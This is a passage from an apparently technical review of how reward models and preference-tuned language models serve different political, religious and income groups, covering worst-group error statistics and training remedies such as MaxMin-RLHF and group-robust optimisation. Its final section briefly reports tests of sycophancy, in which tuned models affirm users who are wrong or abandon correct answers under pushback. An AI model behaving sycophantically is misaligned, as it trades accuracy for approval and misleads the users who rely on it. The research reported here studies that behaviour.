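Researchers have published few results on how accurately reward models predict the choices of each political, religious or income group. Elle's audit used PRISM but measured how closely reward models matched a group as a whole, rather than how often they correctly predicted a member's choice. PRISM includes religion and the US–German data include political leaning, so researchers could calculate some of these accuracies from existing data.

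The nearest evidence concerns opinions. *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (2025) reports how accurately a language model predicted individual Americans' survey answers. Accuracy was higher for people on the left and lower for people with low incomes, while religious affiliation made no significant difference. The model did worst on low-income people with centrist views. Opinions and response preferences seem to be only loosely connected, so the groups may not rank in the same order for reward models.

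Any such comparison would also need to allow for people's inconsistency. In PRISM-X, participants rated and ranked the same four conversations, but they ranked their highest-rated conversation first only 68.8 per cent of the time. Given a participant's profile and the four conversations, GPT-4o identified the first-ranked one 40.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. If one religious group's members were less consistent than another's, a reward model would predict their choices less accurately even if it captured both groups' preferences equally well.

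### Who rates, and what they ask

People on Prolific decide for themselves whether to join a study. PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately White, Western and educated. In the US–German study, only 19 per cent called themselves conservative or rather conservative and 4 per cent were over 60. Ali and colleagues also removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing quality checks, which could have changed the mix of participants further. Only about a third of PRISM's participants took part in the follow-up.

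As with Pew's panel, matching a sample to the population doesn't remove selection within each group. YouGov matched its samples to each country's population on traits such as age, education and region, but not on party or religion. People who distrust AI may be less willing to spend an hour talking to chatbots. If this distrust is common in a religious group, the members who take part may be unusually close to the average user, which would make the group's measured error too small.

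Letting raters write their own prompts makes the data more realistic but harder to compare across groups. Suppose two groups would both give a model's recipes 70 points and its political answers 50. If one group asks about politics half the time and the other a quarter of the time, and both otherwise ask for recipes, their average ratings will be 60 and 65 even though their preferences are identical. In PRISM, Black participants asked about climate change less often than White participants did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. The groups' topics still overlapped considerably, and Kirk and colleagues found that 84 per cent of clusters of similar prompts came from a mix of people at least as varied as chance would produce.

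Fixed prompts remove this problem, but raters may judge answers to questions they would never ask, such as the insults about women in the US–German material. Community Alignment combines the two approaches. The researchers set some opening prompts, and participants wrote the others and all the later messages. At least ten people judged the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare groups on identical material and check whether the differences persist in conversations people started themselves.

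## Testing whether a measured worst group is real

In every partition, some group has the largest measured error, even when a model fits all the groups equally well. In the survey fits by Collina and colleagues, the worst-fit groups had errors only 5 to 20 per cent above their partition's mean, and the worst-fit religious group changed from one survey to the next. Gaps that small could be real, but they could also come from having too few respondents or from some other attribute that a group's members tend to share.

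### How noise picks a worst group

For a simple random sample of *n* people, the standard error of a share *p* is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At one half, this is 0.071 for 50 respondents and 0.016 for 1,000.

Suppose a model's prediction is 0.10 too low for each of five groups on a yes-or-no question where opinion is split about evenly. Four groups have 1,000 respondents each and the fifth has 50. The group of 50 will have the largest measured error 41 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if all five groups were the same size. It will also have the smallest measured error 41 per cent of the time, because sampling noise can lower its measured error as well as raise it.

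With many questions, the small group no longer has an equal chance of looking best, because noise inflates its RMSE. If ε is the true error,

$$\text{expected squared error measured} = \varepsilon^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

If the true error is 0.10 in every group, the measured RMSE is about 0.122 for the group of 50 and 0.101 for the others. If the noise is independent across questions, the small group looks worst about 87 per cent of the time with 20 questions and over 99 per cent of the time with 100. The same people answer every question, so the noise is partly shared and the false ranking is less consistent. But the average inflation remains, and asking more questions doesn't reduce it.

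This could matter for the smaller religious groups in Collina and colleagues' fits. If every group had a true RMSE of 0.20, noise alone would raise the measured RMSE of a group of 50 by about 6 per cent, which is within the reported range of 5 to 20 per cent. The increase for a group of 250 would be only 1 per cent, so this kind of noise is a poor explanation for large groups.

Even when groups are equal in size, the largest measured error is usually too high, because the largest of several noisy estimates is usually one that noise pushed up. If twelve groups of 200 people all have a true error of 0.10 on one evenly split question, the largest measured error averages about 0.16. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and medical researchers meet it when they search trial data for the patients whom a drug helps or harms most. According to *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after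 Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026), the bias is negligible when one group is clearly ahead of the rest, but about as large as the estimate's standard error when the groups are nearly tied. In simulations from *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026), picking the largest effect tended to pick the smallest group when there was no true difference between groups.

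### Checks and corrections

One check is to choose the worst group using half the questions and measure its error on the other half. If its error was highest because of a few unusual questions, the gap between it and the other groups should shrink. This check doesn't fix a shortage of respondents, because the same 50 people answered both halves. The error bands that Collina and colleagues plot have the same limitation, because they show how much the error varies between sets of questions, not between sets of respondents.

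Subtracting the estimated sampling variance from each answer's squared error before taking the mean removes the inflation from small samples on average. In the example above, this lowers the mean squared error for the group of 50 from 0.015 to 0.010, so its RMSE returns to 0.10. The corrected figure is still noisy, and with weighted survey data the calculation has to use a smaller effective sample size.

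An interval for the gap between two groups is more informative than a ranking. On one evenly split question, the gap between a group of 50 and a group of 1,000 has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.14. Checking whether the two groups' separate intervals overlap can miss a gap that an interval for the gap itself would detect. For groups of equal size, a gap of 2.8 standard errors of a single estimate is distinguishable from zero, but the separate intervals overlap until the gap exceeds 3.9.

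Testing many gaps produces false findings. The five OpinionQA partitions for politics, religion and income contain 107 pairs of groups, and if no pair truly differed, about five would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0005. A false discovery rate correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. Bonferroni can be stricter than necessary when groups share most of their members. In the medical simulations, for example, 151 nested candidate groups behaved like about two independent ones.

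These corrections apply to comparisons between groups, but the worst group's estimated error also needs adjusting if the same data were used to identify the group. *Sharp Inference on Selected Subgroups in Observational Studies* (2021) proposes two corrections based on the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to see how much the result varies. Resampling also shows how often the same group comes out worst. If a group comes out worst in a third of the resamples, the evidence that it is the worst is weak.

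Shrinkage pulls each estimate towards the mean, and pulls noisy estimates hardest. If *m* is a group's measured error, $\bar m$ the mean over groups, *s* the standard error and τ the standard deviation of the true errors between groups, the adjusted estimate is

$$\bar m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(m - \bar m)$$

Suppose the mean is 0.10 and τ is 0.02. A measured error of 0.20 in a group of 50 shrinks to 0.107, while a measured error of 0.13 in a group of 1,000 shrinks only to 0.118, so the larger group is now the worst. Shrunken estimates are closer to the true errors on average. But if the small group's true error were 0.20, shrinkage would hide it, and detecting it would require more respondents from that group.

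### Confounding between attributes

A gap between groups can be too large to be due to chance and still have little to do with the attribute that defines them. Suppose a model's error is 0.15 for every Republican and 0.05 for every Democrat, whatever their religion. If 60 per cent of Protestants and 30 per cent of non-religious people are Republicans, and the rest are Democrats, the average error is 0.11 for Protestants and 0.08 for non-religious people, but Protestants and non-religious people in the same party have the same error.

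The unadjusted figure is the relevant one for a guarantee, because Protestants face an average error of 0.11 whatever the cause. The cause matters for the remedy, because a developer who recruited more Protestant raters to close the gap might recruit mostly Democrats and leave the gap unchanged.

Regression can separate the effects of different attributes if enough people combine them in different ways. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK talked to pairs of anonymous chatbots and picked the better one. The paper's statistical model gives each of 28 chatbots an overall score plus separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. It fits these together so that a preference typical of the young isn't attributed to Democrats just because many young people are Democrats. A chatbot's rank in an age group differed from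 its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Some of this difference is noise, because many of the lower-ranked chatbots were nearly tied. But the groups were of similar size, so noise is unlikely to explain why ranks shifted nearly twice as much by age as by politics.

### Simulated answers for 340 people

Huang and Lee's *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (November 2026) applied this kind of regression to party, religion and income together. Huang and Lee gave three language models the sex, age, education, family income, religion and party identification of 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. They asked the models to predict how each person had answered two questions, one on whether vaccines are safe (five options) and one on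 confidence in the federal government to ensure the safety of COVID-19 vaccines (three options). The table gives the errors on the first question, in steps along the scale.

| Model | Mean error, Democrats | Mean error, Republicans | Added error per step towards "strong Republican" (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 1.62 | 0.19 |
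| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 | 1.23 | 0.12 |

All three models erred more for Republicans than for Democrats, but GPT-5.4-mini's worst group was independents, with an error of 0.99. The last column holds the other five attributes constant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest party gap and predicted that 34 per cent of respondents would say vaccines are unsafe, when only 4 per cent did. It probably exaggerated how much Republicans distrust vaccines. Differences between groups were smaller on the second question, where only Gemini's error clearly rose with Republican identification.

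With the other attributes held constant, Huang and Lee could not distinguish any effect of income, religion or sex from zero, in any model or on either question. The evidence for party effects on vaccine safety is stronger. After a Bonferroni correction for all 48 coefficients in the regressions, the party effects for Claude and Gemini would remain significant, but the one for GPT-5.4-mini would not.

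The null results for religion and income are weak evidence that those effects are absent. The sample had 135 Protestants, 76 Catholics, 97 people without a religion and 32 people of all other religions. For GPT-5.4-mini on vaccine safety, the estimated difference between the last two groups is −0.01, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.35 to 0.32. That interval includes effects larger than the model's gap between Republicans and Democrats. For Claude, a Protestant effect would need to be about 0.31 steps for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The income estimates are also imprecise, although reporting them per $10,000 makes their intervals look narrow. For two households $100,000 apart, Claude's interval runs from an error 0.29 lower for the richer household to one 0.07 higher.

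Huang and Lee also had to merge Jews, Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists into one category, which would hide the difference if a model's error was high for one of these groups and low for another. Only 38 per cent of eligible people took part in the follow-up survey that asked the vaccine questions. Vaccines also divide Americans by party more than most topics do, so party may stand out less elsewhere.

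How a prompt conveys identity can also change the measured gaps. Huang and Lee's models agreed better with people's confidence in federal oversight when the profile was formatted like a survey record with party first. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), a cue's effects on a model's responses correlated at 0.98 between Black and White users when the type of cue was the same, but at only 0.66 for users of the same race when the type of cue differed. Names produced almost no difference between the two groups, and explicit descriptions produced a somewhat larger one, so a gap that appears with descriptions may disappear with names.

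### Where attributes cross

With *K* yes-or-no attributes there are up to $2^K$ combinations, and even a large sample can leave some of them nearly empty. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 5,000 hospital patients that includes 620 women over 80, only six of whom are Hispanic. Analysts often drop such groups or fold them into "other", and then nobody can tell how well a system serves them.

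A model can fit every attribute perfectly and fail at every crossing. Suppose people divide into four equal parts, with these shares answering yes to a question:

| | Religious | Not religious | Party average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Democrats | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average by religion | 0.6 | 0.6 | |

A model that predicts 0.6 for everyone has no error for Republicans, Democrats, religious people or non-religious people, but it is off by 0.20 for all four combinations of party and religion. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend testing models on attribute combinations that were not in the training data, instead of assuming that a model that does well on each attribute alone will do well on those combinations.

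It is unclear how often real preferences look like this. In the European audit of commercial chatbots, interactions between attributes added little to the predictions. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) did find effects of combined attributes in ratings of harmful language, but the patterns varied considerably across datasets.

Herlihy and colleagues estimate a system's performance on small crossings with a regression that has a term for each attribute and for every combination of attributes. The method shrinks these terms unless the data support them, so the estimate for a group of six also uses data from people who share some of its attributes. It was considerably more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for small groups. For a crossing with very few members, though, the estimate depends mostly on the assumption that the attributes' effects add up, which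 in the example above would give 0.6 for every cell. Brodkey and colleagues' training algorithm gives guarantees for overlapping groups, but only for groups on its list.

### How much a group label tells about a person

Groups can differ widely even when most of the variation in answers is within them. If 70 per cent of one party and 30 per cent of an equally large party say yes to a question, party explains only 16 per cent of the variance in individual answers. Someone who guessed each person's answer from their party would still be wrong 30 per cent of the time. But a model that ignored party would be off by 20 percentage points for both groups, which is a serious error for a group.

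In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how much demographic attributes help a language model predict people's ratings of texts. They trained the model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, covering politeness, offensiveness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. One version received only the text, another also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third received the text and a number identifying the rater. On new texts rated by people in the training data, the attributes improved predictions, but the number improved them much more, and adding the attributes to the number brought no further improvement. For people outside the training data, the attributes made almost no difference. They had helped mainly with raters whose combination of attributes was unique and therefore identified them individually.

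Earlier research found more benefit from using social attributes. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports that demographic information improved predictions of individual ratings by 10 per cent, and by 22 per cent when combined with survey answers. Identifying the raters didn't help and may have hurt, so the attributes seem less likely to have helped in this study by identifying individual raters.

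Some apparent group effects come from treating one person's ratings as if they came from many people. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found that race and age affected how offensive people thought online comments were. The 13,036 ratings came from 262 people, about 50 each. If a fifth of the variation in ratings comes from some raters being stricter than others, ignoring this makes the standard errors for race about 3.3 times too small. Hispanic raters' scores were 0.41 points lower than the reference group's, a gap of 5.2 standard errors as reported, but it would be 1.6 after this correction. When Maurer and colleagues reanalysed these ratings and accounted for each rater's strictness, they found no remaining average effect of any rater attribute, including politics. The same was true of a hate speech dataset that recorded religion and income. Their method is designed to shrink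 small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have missed modest ones.

None of these datasets asked people to choose between two chatbot responses on a contested political question, where party probably predicts more. Still, they support the objection that a group's average may describe few of its members. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning from individuals instead, and adds that the same person wants different responses depending on the task and the situation. People can also mean different things by the same word. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read what 1,500 PRISM participants wrote about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, but some meant claims with sources, others expert opinion, and others a willingness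 to voice unpopular views.

Opinions can be more uniform within more narrowly defined groups. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports that in US election surveys, more than 95 per cent of members shared one opinion on abortion in 40 per cent of the subgroups formed by crossing attributes. Small subgroup sizes may explain part of this, because three people drawn at random from a group that splits 60 to 40 will all agree 28 per cent of the time.

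### Groups when individual data are scarce

Learning from individuals takes data that most of them haven't supplied. Suppose members of a group would choose the more cautious of two responses with probabilities that average 0.6 and have a standard deviation of 0.2. Predicting 0.6 for a new member is typically off by 0.2. An estimate from the member's own choices is typically off by 0.45 after one choice and is as accurate as the group average only after five. Combining the two estimates at that point cuts the error to 0.14. Five choices is not many, but a member may have to supply that many for each kind of choice, since choices about recipes reveal little about what someone wants to hear on abortion.

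Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how quickly choices reveal a person's tastes, using about 128,000 comparisons from Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous responses. By their estimates, if the best of ten models' responses were chosen for each prompt and user, it would beat the best single model's response 65 per cent of the time. Choosing by prompt alone would lower this to 54 per cent. In simulations, 40 choices per user closed 58 per cent of the gap in utility between choosing by prompt alone and choosing by prompt and user. Individual data are therefore valuable, but 40 choices don't give the full benefit, and a new user has made none. Fradkin and colleagues didn't use social attributes, so their results don't show how much a group label would add for new users.

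Knowing a group's average would add little if groups barely differ. In the example where the group's average is 0.6, using a population average of 0.55 instead raises the typical error only from 0.20 to 0.21, while using a population average of 0.3 raises it to 0.36. By this standard, party is a useful starting point for predicting opinions on vaccines, but age and gender are poor ones for predicting whether someone will find a comment offensive.

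Pooling answers from a group can also reveal errors that are hard to detect for one person. If a model is 0.10 too low for every member of a religious group, one member would have to answer about 100 comparable questions before the error stood out from chance. A thousand members answering one question each would reduce the margin of error to 0.03. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) makes the same point about ratings, which are noisy for a single person and less noisy when averaged. A guarantee for the group can therefore protect members from a shared error even when there is too little data on each of them to detect it.

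## Training experiments that try to improve the worst group

A reward model trained on pooled data should predict a minority's choices less accurately as the minority's share of the data falls. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this with two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4, which chose between responses according to written descriptions of each group's preferences. The last column of the table shows the average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the annotators.

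| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At a majority-to-minority ratio of only 2:1, accuracy for the minority was already below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. At 10:1 it was 28 points lower than with equal groups, but the weighted average was slightly higher, so a company that tracked only that average would miss the decline.

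Chakraborty and colleagues found the same thing in a smaller test, where they trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. In 80 per cent of the preference data the more positive review won, and in the other 20 per cent the shorter one won. After pooled training, the model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

### Maximising the lowest reward

MaxMin-RLHF, the remedy that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, doesn't need group labels. It works as follows:

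1. Start with one reward model for each group thought to exist.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's recorded choices.
3. Refit each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. Train the language model. At each step, calculate its average score under every reward model, find the lowest, and adjust the language model to raise that one, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point.

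If the current scores are 1.2 and 0.4, for example, training works on the second group until its score catches up with the first.

The method sorted all the simulated annotators into the correct groups after four rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues then compared the trained language models with their starting model, Tulu2-7B, for three pairs of groups, using 50 prompts and GPT-4 as the judge. The minority groups preferred the trained model's response 45 or 46 per cent of the time after pooled training at 10:1, and 56 to 60 per cent of the time after MaxMin-RLHF.

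This comparison favors MaxMin-RLHF because its reward models learned from equal numbers of annotators in each group. Pooled training with equal groups is a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, MaxMin-RLHF still had a higher win rate for all six groups, but by only 1 to 8 points, and a win rate measured on 50 prompts has a margin of error of about 14 points.

In the film review test, MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. One review could please both groups because the majority barely cared about length and the minority barely cared about sentiment. This would be impossible if the two groups wanted opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question, such as one about abortion.

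### Raising the weight of groups with high loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), apply a similar idea to direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. Their method needs to know each person's group. It gives every group a weight and minimises the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\pi) \;=\; \min_{\pi} \; \max_{\alpha} \; \sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\pi)$$

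Here $L_g$ is the average training loss on group *g*'s comparisons, π is the language model, and the weights $\alpha_g$ are nonnegative and add up to one. The two sides are equal because a weighted average of losses is largest when all the weight is on the worst group.

The algorithm gradually shifts weight toward the group with the highest loss. In each round, it draws a comparison at random and raises the weight of the group it came from, by more when the loss is higher. It then rescales the weights to add up to one and updates the language model in proportion to that group's weight. If group A's loss stays 0.3 above group B's and the step size is 0.01, A's weight relative to B's grows by a factor of about 1.35 after 100 rounds and about 20 after 1,000. If A's loss falls below B's, the weight moves back toward B.

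Small groups come up less often in the random draws, so the algorithm scales up their updates. A comparison from a group with 2 per cent of the data counts 50 times as much as it otherwise would. This stops the group from being ignored, but magnifies the effect of any mistakes in its labels.

Both methods resemble distributionally robust optimisation, an older machine learning approach that trains a model to do as well as possible under the least favourable mix of data. Ramesh and colleagues trace their method to work from 2019, when Oren and colleagues used the approach to train language models that had to handle many topics, and Sagawa and colleagues used it for image recognition. Chakraborty and colleagues took their objective from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, but it has the same mathematical form.

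Giving every group equal total weight corrects for differences in size, but not for one group being harder to learn than another. In simulations where groups differed in both size and difficulty, Ramesh and colleagues found that their adaptive weights led to a lower worst-group loss than equal weights did.

They then trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each country's most common answer counted as the preferred response, and a randomly chosen alternative as the rejected one. Over five runs, group-robust training lowered the loss of the worst country, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the spread between countries. It gave more weight to the two countries that the model had predicted worst before preference training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, and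 Japan had supplied the most data, so the worst group isn't always the one with the least data.

The method adds the user's group to the prompt, so the trained model can answer Egyptian and Japanese users differently. The groups compete for a small model's limited capacity and training time, but the model doesn't have to give them all the same answer. The results are therefore weak evidence about a system that does.

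### When the worst group is divided

A high loss can mean that a model serves a group badly, or that the group's members disagree. Suppose members of one group choose response A over response B 60 per cent of the time, and members of another 90 per cent. With perfect predictions, the average loss is 0.67 for the divided group and 0.33 for the united one. Training that minimises the larger loss concentrates on the divided group, although nothing can improve its predictions. The prediction for the united group could fall from 90 to about 51 per cent before its loss became the larger one. Careless raters have the same effect, because random choices can't be predicted either.

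Maximising the lowest reward has a related problem. Suppose a nearly indifferent group scores response A at 0.1 and B at −0.1, while a group with strong preferences scores them at −2 and 2. If a system produces B more than half the time, the indifferent group's average score falls below zero and becomes the lowest. The max–min solution is to produce each response half the time, which gives both groups an average of zero. Compared with always producing B, this lowers the second group's average by 2 points to spare the first group a loss of 0.1.

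Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, state a general version of this. According to their Lemma 4.1, the group with the lowest reward under max–min training is the one whose ideal language model spreads its probability most evenly over the possible responses. The lemma can't hold for raw scores in general, because they have no fixed zero point. But when the scores are centred on zero, as in the example, a group with weak preferences tends to hold the others back.

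Regret avoids much of this difficulty. A group's regret is the reward it would get from its own best model minus the reward it gets from the shared one. In the example, minimising the larger regret means producing B about 95 per cent of the time, which leaves each group with a regret of 0.19. In the earlier example about losses, the divided group would have no regret, and a prediction of 51 per cent for the united group would count as a serious failure. Brodkey and colleagues' groupwise algorithm also compares each group's result with what that group could have had.

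Chidambaram and colleagues developed a training method based on regret. It first trains a separate language model for each type of annotator, then trains a shared model on everyone's comparisons, repeatedly raising the weight of the types with the largest regret. They tested it on simulated annotators based on survey answers from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Mexicans were the second-largest group, at 30 per cent of the annotators. Their regret was 3.18 under ordinary direct preference optimisation and 1.73 under the new method.

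Measuring regret requires a good estimate of the best result each group could have had. For a small group, that estimate comes from few comparisons, so noise in the group's data can still skew training.

### Missing group labels

Companies often don't know the party, religion or income of the people who supply preference data. MaxMin-RLHF and a method by Chidambaram and colleagues both infer groups from people's choices. The second method can divide one person's data between groups. If someone's choices suggest a 0.7 probability of belonging to one group and 0.3 of belonging to another, their data counts towards the two groups' models in those proportions.

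Chidambaram and colleagues prove that this kind of inference needs more than one choice between two responses from each person, even with unlimited people. If half the population scores responses one way and the other half scores them the opposite way, their choices split evenly, just as they would if everyone were indifferent.

Adding a third option can reveal whether a population is divided or indifferent. For example, half the people might score three responses 2, 0 and −2, while the other half score them −2, 0 and 2. About 44 per cent of people would then choose the first response, 12 per cent the second and 44 per cent the third. In an indifferent population, each response would get a third of the choices. Given unlimited people, one choice among three options from each person is enough to recover the full distribution of preferences under certain conditions, including that scores are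 weighted sums of known features.

Chidambaram and colleagues' method modestly improved accuracy for the worst-served group. They simulated three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and collected one choice per person. With three options to choose from, their method was 58 per cent accurate for each of the opposed types and 63 per cent for the third. Ordinary training reached 53 and 51 per cent for the opposed types and 67 per cent for the third, so the method reduced accuracy for the best-served type. Models trained on large amounts of data with the true labels reached 71 to 77 per cent.

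Inferred groups may also differ from the groups a promise covers. If people's choices differ mainly in how long they like responses to be, an algorithm will group them by that preference, and each cluster could contain the same mix of Catholics and atheists. A model might then serve the inferred groups equally well but serve Catholics worse than atheists.

### Very small minorities

MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model on that group's choices alone. If a group supplies 1 per cent of the data, its reward model can be badly wrong, and maximising that model's score won't help the group much. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the minority in the film review test had to supply about 20 per cent of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

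One proposal is to share part of the reward model across groups. A shared layer, trained on everyone's choices, learns traits that people in any group might value, such as correctness or brevity. Each group then has its own small set of weights on those traits. A minority with 100 comparisons therefore only needs enough data to estimate its weights.

According to their theory, each group's error shrinks with the size of the whole dataset, which is too optimistic. A group's weights can only be estimated from its own choices, so they cannot be estimated as precisely for a group that supplied one comparison as for one that supplied thousands. The proof treats the error as if it were the same for every group.

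The experiments give more qualified support. The table shows the minority's average score on two tasks, writing film reviews and solving school maths problems. In the maths task, the majority wanted short solutions, the minority wanted detailed ones, and both groups cared somewhat about correctness.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, shared layer | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, shared layer |
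|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Training on the true preferences would have given the minority about 0.81 on reviews and a little over 0.4 on maths. The shared layer helped at every minority proportion tested on reviews, but on maths MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority supplied 15 per cent of the data. This pattern makes sense if sharing pulls a minority towards the majority's tastes, which is worthwhile only when the minority has little data of its own. The maths scores don't change smoothly with the minority's proportion, though, so some of the differences probably come from chance in training. These tables also leave out the majority's scores, so they don't show how much the majority lost.

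### Helping a minority without hurting the majority

Personalised reward models predict a person's choices from that person's history. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) set the stricter goal of improving these models' accuracy for people with rare preferences without lowering it for anyone else.

One method trains a general reward model on everyone's data, then makes copies and trains each copy further on one minority group. It then trains a single model to reproduce the general model's predictions for the majority and the matching copy's predictions for each minority. This final model needs a user's history but no group label.

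In a dataset with five types of preference, continued training of the specialists on minority data raised accuracy for the minorities from 70 to 83 per cent but lowered it for the majority from 78 to 49 per cent. The combined model reached 74 per cent for the minorities and 79 per cent for the majority.

Most of the minorities' improvement came from personalisation itself. An ordinary reward model scored 31 per cent for them, and the personalised model that PAFO builds on scored 70 per cent before PAFO's extra steps. But two other personalised methods stayed below 34 per cent, so having data on individuals doesn't guarantee a good fit to people with unusual preferences. The minorities here are people with rare preferences, not social groups, and a religious group could include members with common preferences and members with rare ones.

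### Worst-group and average results side by side

The tests by Chakraborty and colleagues and by Chidambaram and colleagues weight every group equally when computing averages. Zhao, Ni and colleagues use "worst" for the combined accuracy across all minority users and "average" for the accuracy across all users.

| Test and measure | Standard training, worst | Standard training, average | Remedy, worst | Remedy, average |
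|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF, first pair of groups, win rate | 52.0% | 54.0% | 57.5% | 58.8% |
| MaxMin-RLHF, second pair | 53.7% | 53.9% | 54.5% | 55.3% |
| MaxMin-RLHF, third pair | 52.6% | 54.2% | 55.6% | 56.7% |
| Min–max regret, four countries (lower is better) | 3.18 | 0.99 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| Min–max regret, personality types (lower is better) | 4.14 | 1.40 | 3.44 | 1.30 |
| PAFO, five preference types, accuracy | 69.7% | 77.1% | 74.5% | 78.1% |
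| Extra weight on minorities, same data, accuracy | 69.7% | 77.1% | 72.7% | 75.8% |

The average fell only in the last row, where the method simply gave minority data more weight. These results are better than theory would suggest. Ramesh and colleagues warn that methods of this kind often improve results for the worst group but worsen the average or the best group's results, and they offer a setting that balances the two goals.

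The tests probably showed no trade-off because the personalised models could tell people apart and some of the simulated groups had preferences that a single response could satisfy. A trade-off is unavoidable when two groups disagree and everyone must get the same prediction. In the earlier example of a 70 per cent majority and a 30 per cent minority, moving the shared prediction from 0.65 to 0.55 lowers the worst-group error from 0.35 to 0.25 but raises the average person's error from 0.21 to 0.25.

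### Equal data, unequal gains

None of these experiments used American political or income groups. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used such groups in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, but did not try to minimise the worst group's loss. They tuned a separate version of a model for each group and checked whether equal amounts of data led to equal improvements.

The researchers divided OpinionQA respondents into 13 groups by political leaning, gender, education, income and marital status. A language model turned each survey question into a message that a chatbot user might write, and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. The training data always ranked a reply arguing for the group's most common answer above a reply arguing for another. Groups defined by the same trait had the same questions and the same number of reply pairs, for example 28,170 each for Democrats and Republicans.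 The researchers then tested four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 265 new questions and counted how often each model favoured the group's most common answer.

The table shows results averaged over the four models after direct preference optimisation. People who lean towards a party count as members. Low income means under $30,000 and high income means at least $75,000.

| Group | Match before tuning | Match after tuning |
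|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 53.4% |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 41.7% |
| Low income | 40.5% | 49.4% |
| Middle income | 40.6% | 47.4% |
| High income | 39.8% | 46.2% |

All 13 groups gained, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served group widened in all five partitions. The gap between the parties grew from about 6 to 12 points. Democrats gained 6.1 points more than Republicans (95 per cent interval 1.3 to 11.4), and they gained more in all four models. The low-income group gained 2.4 points more than the high-income group, but the interval runs from −2.3 to 6.1, so there may be no real difference.

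Even the political result needs some caution. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues made 11 such comparisons, and the difference between the parties would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all of them. They also trained each version only once, so their intervals reflect the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs. However, four separately developed models agree, which makes a fluke less likely.

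Each group had its own version, so Republicans' smaller gains were not caused by a compromise with Democrats during training. Reweighting the groups, as group-robust methods do, would therefore not have closed this gap. One possible cause is that the models already leaned towards Democrats' opinions, and tuning against that lean is harder. Another is that Republicans' most common answer may more often have only a narrow lead over the next, which makes it harder to predict. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues suggest investigating this by tuning models on random groups of respondents that differ in such properties but not in party. They also point out that unequal gains don't by themselves prove that the procedure is unfair.

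### Side effects on sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Tuning a model on what a group likes to hear could plausibly increase sycophancy, so Zhao, Xiao and colleagues tested the tuned versions on questions unrelated to the survey. They measured seven kinds of behaviour, such as affirming people who were in the wrong in a personal conflict and abandoning a correct answer when a user asked "Are you sure?"

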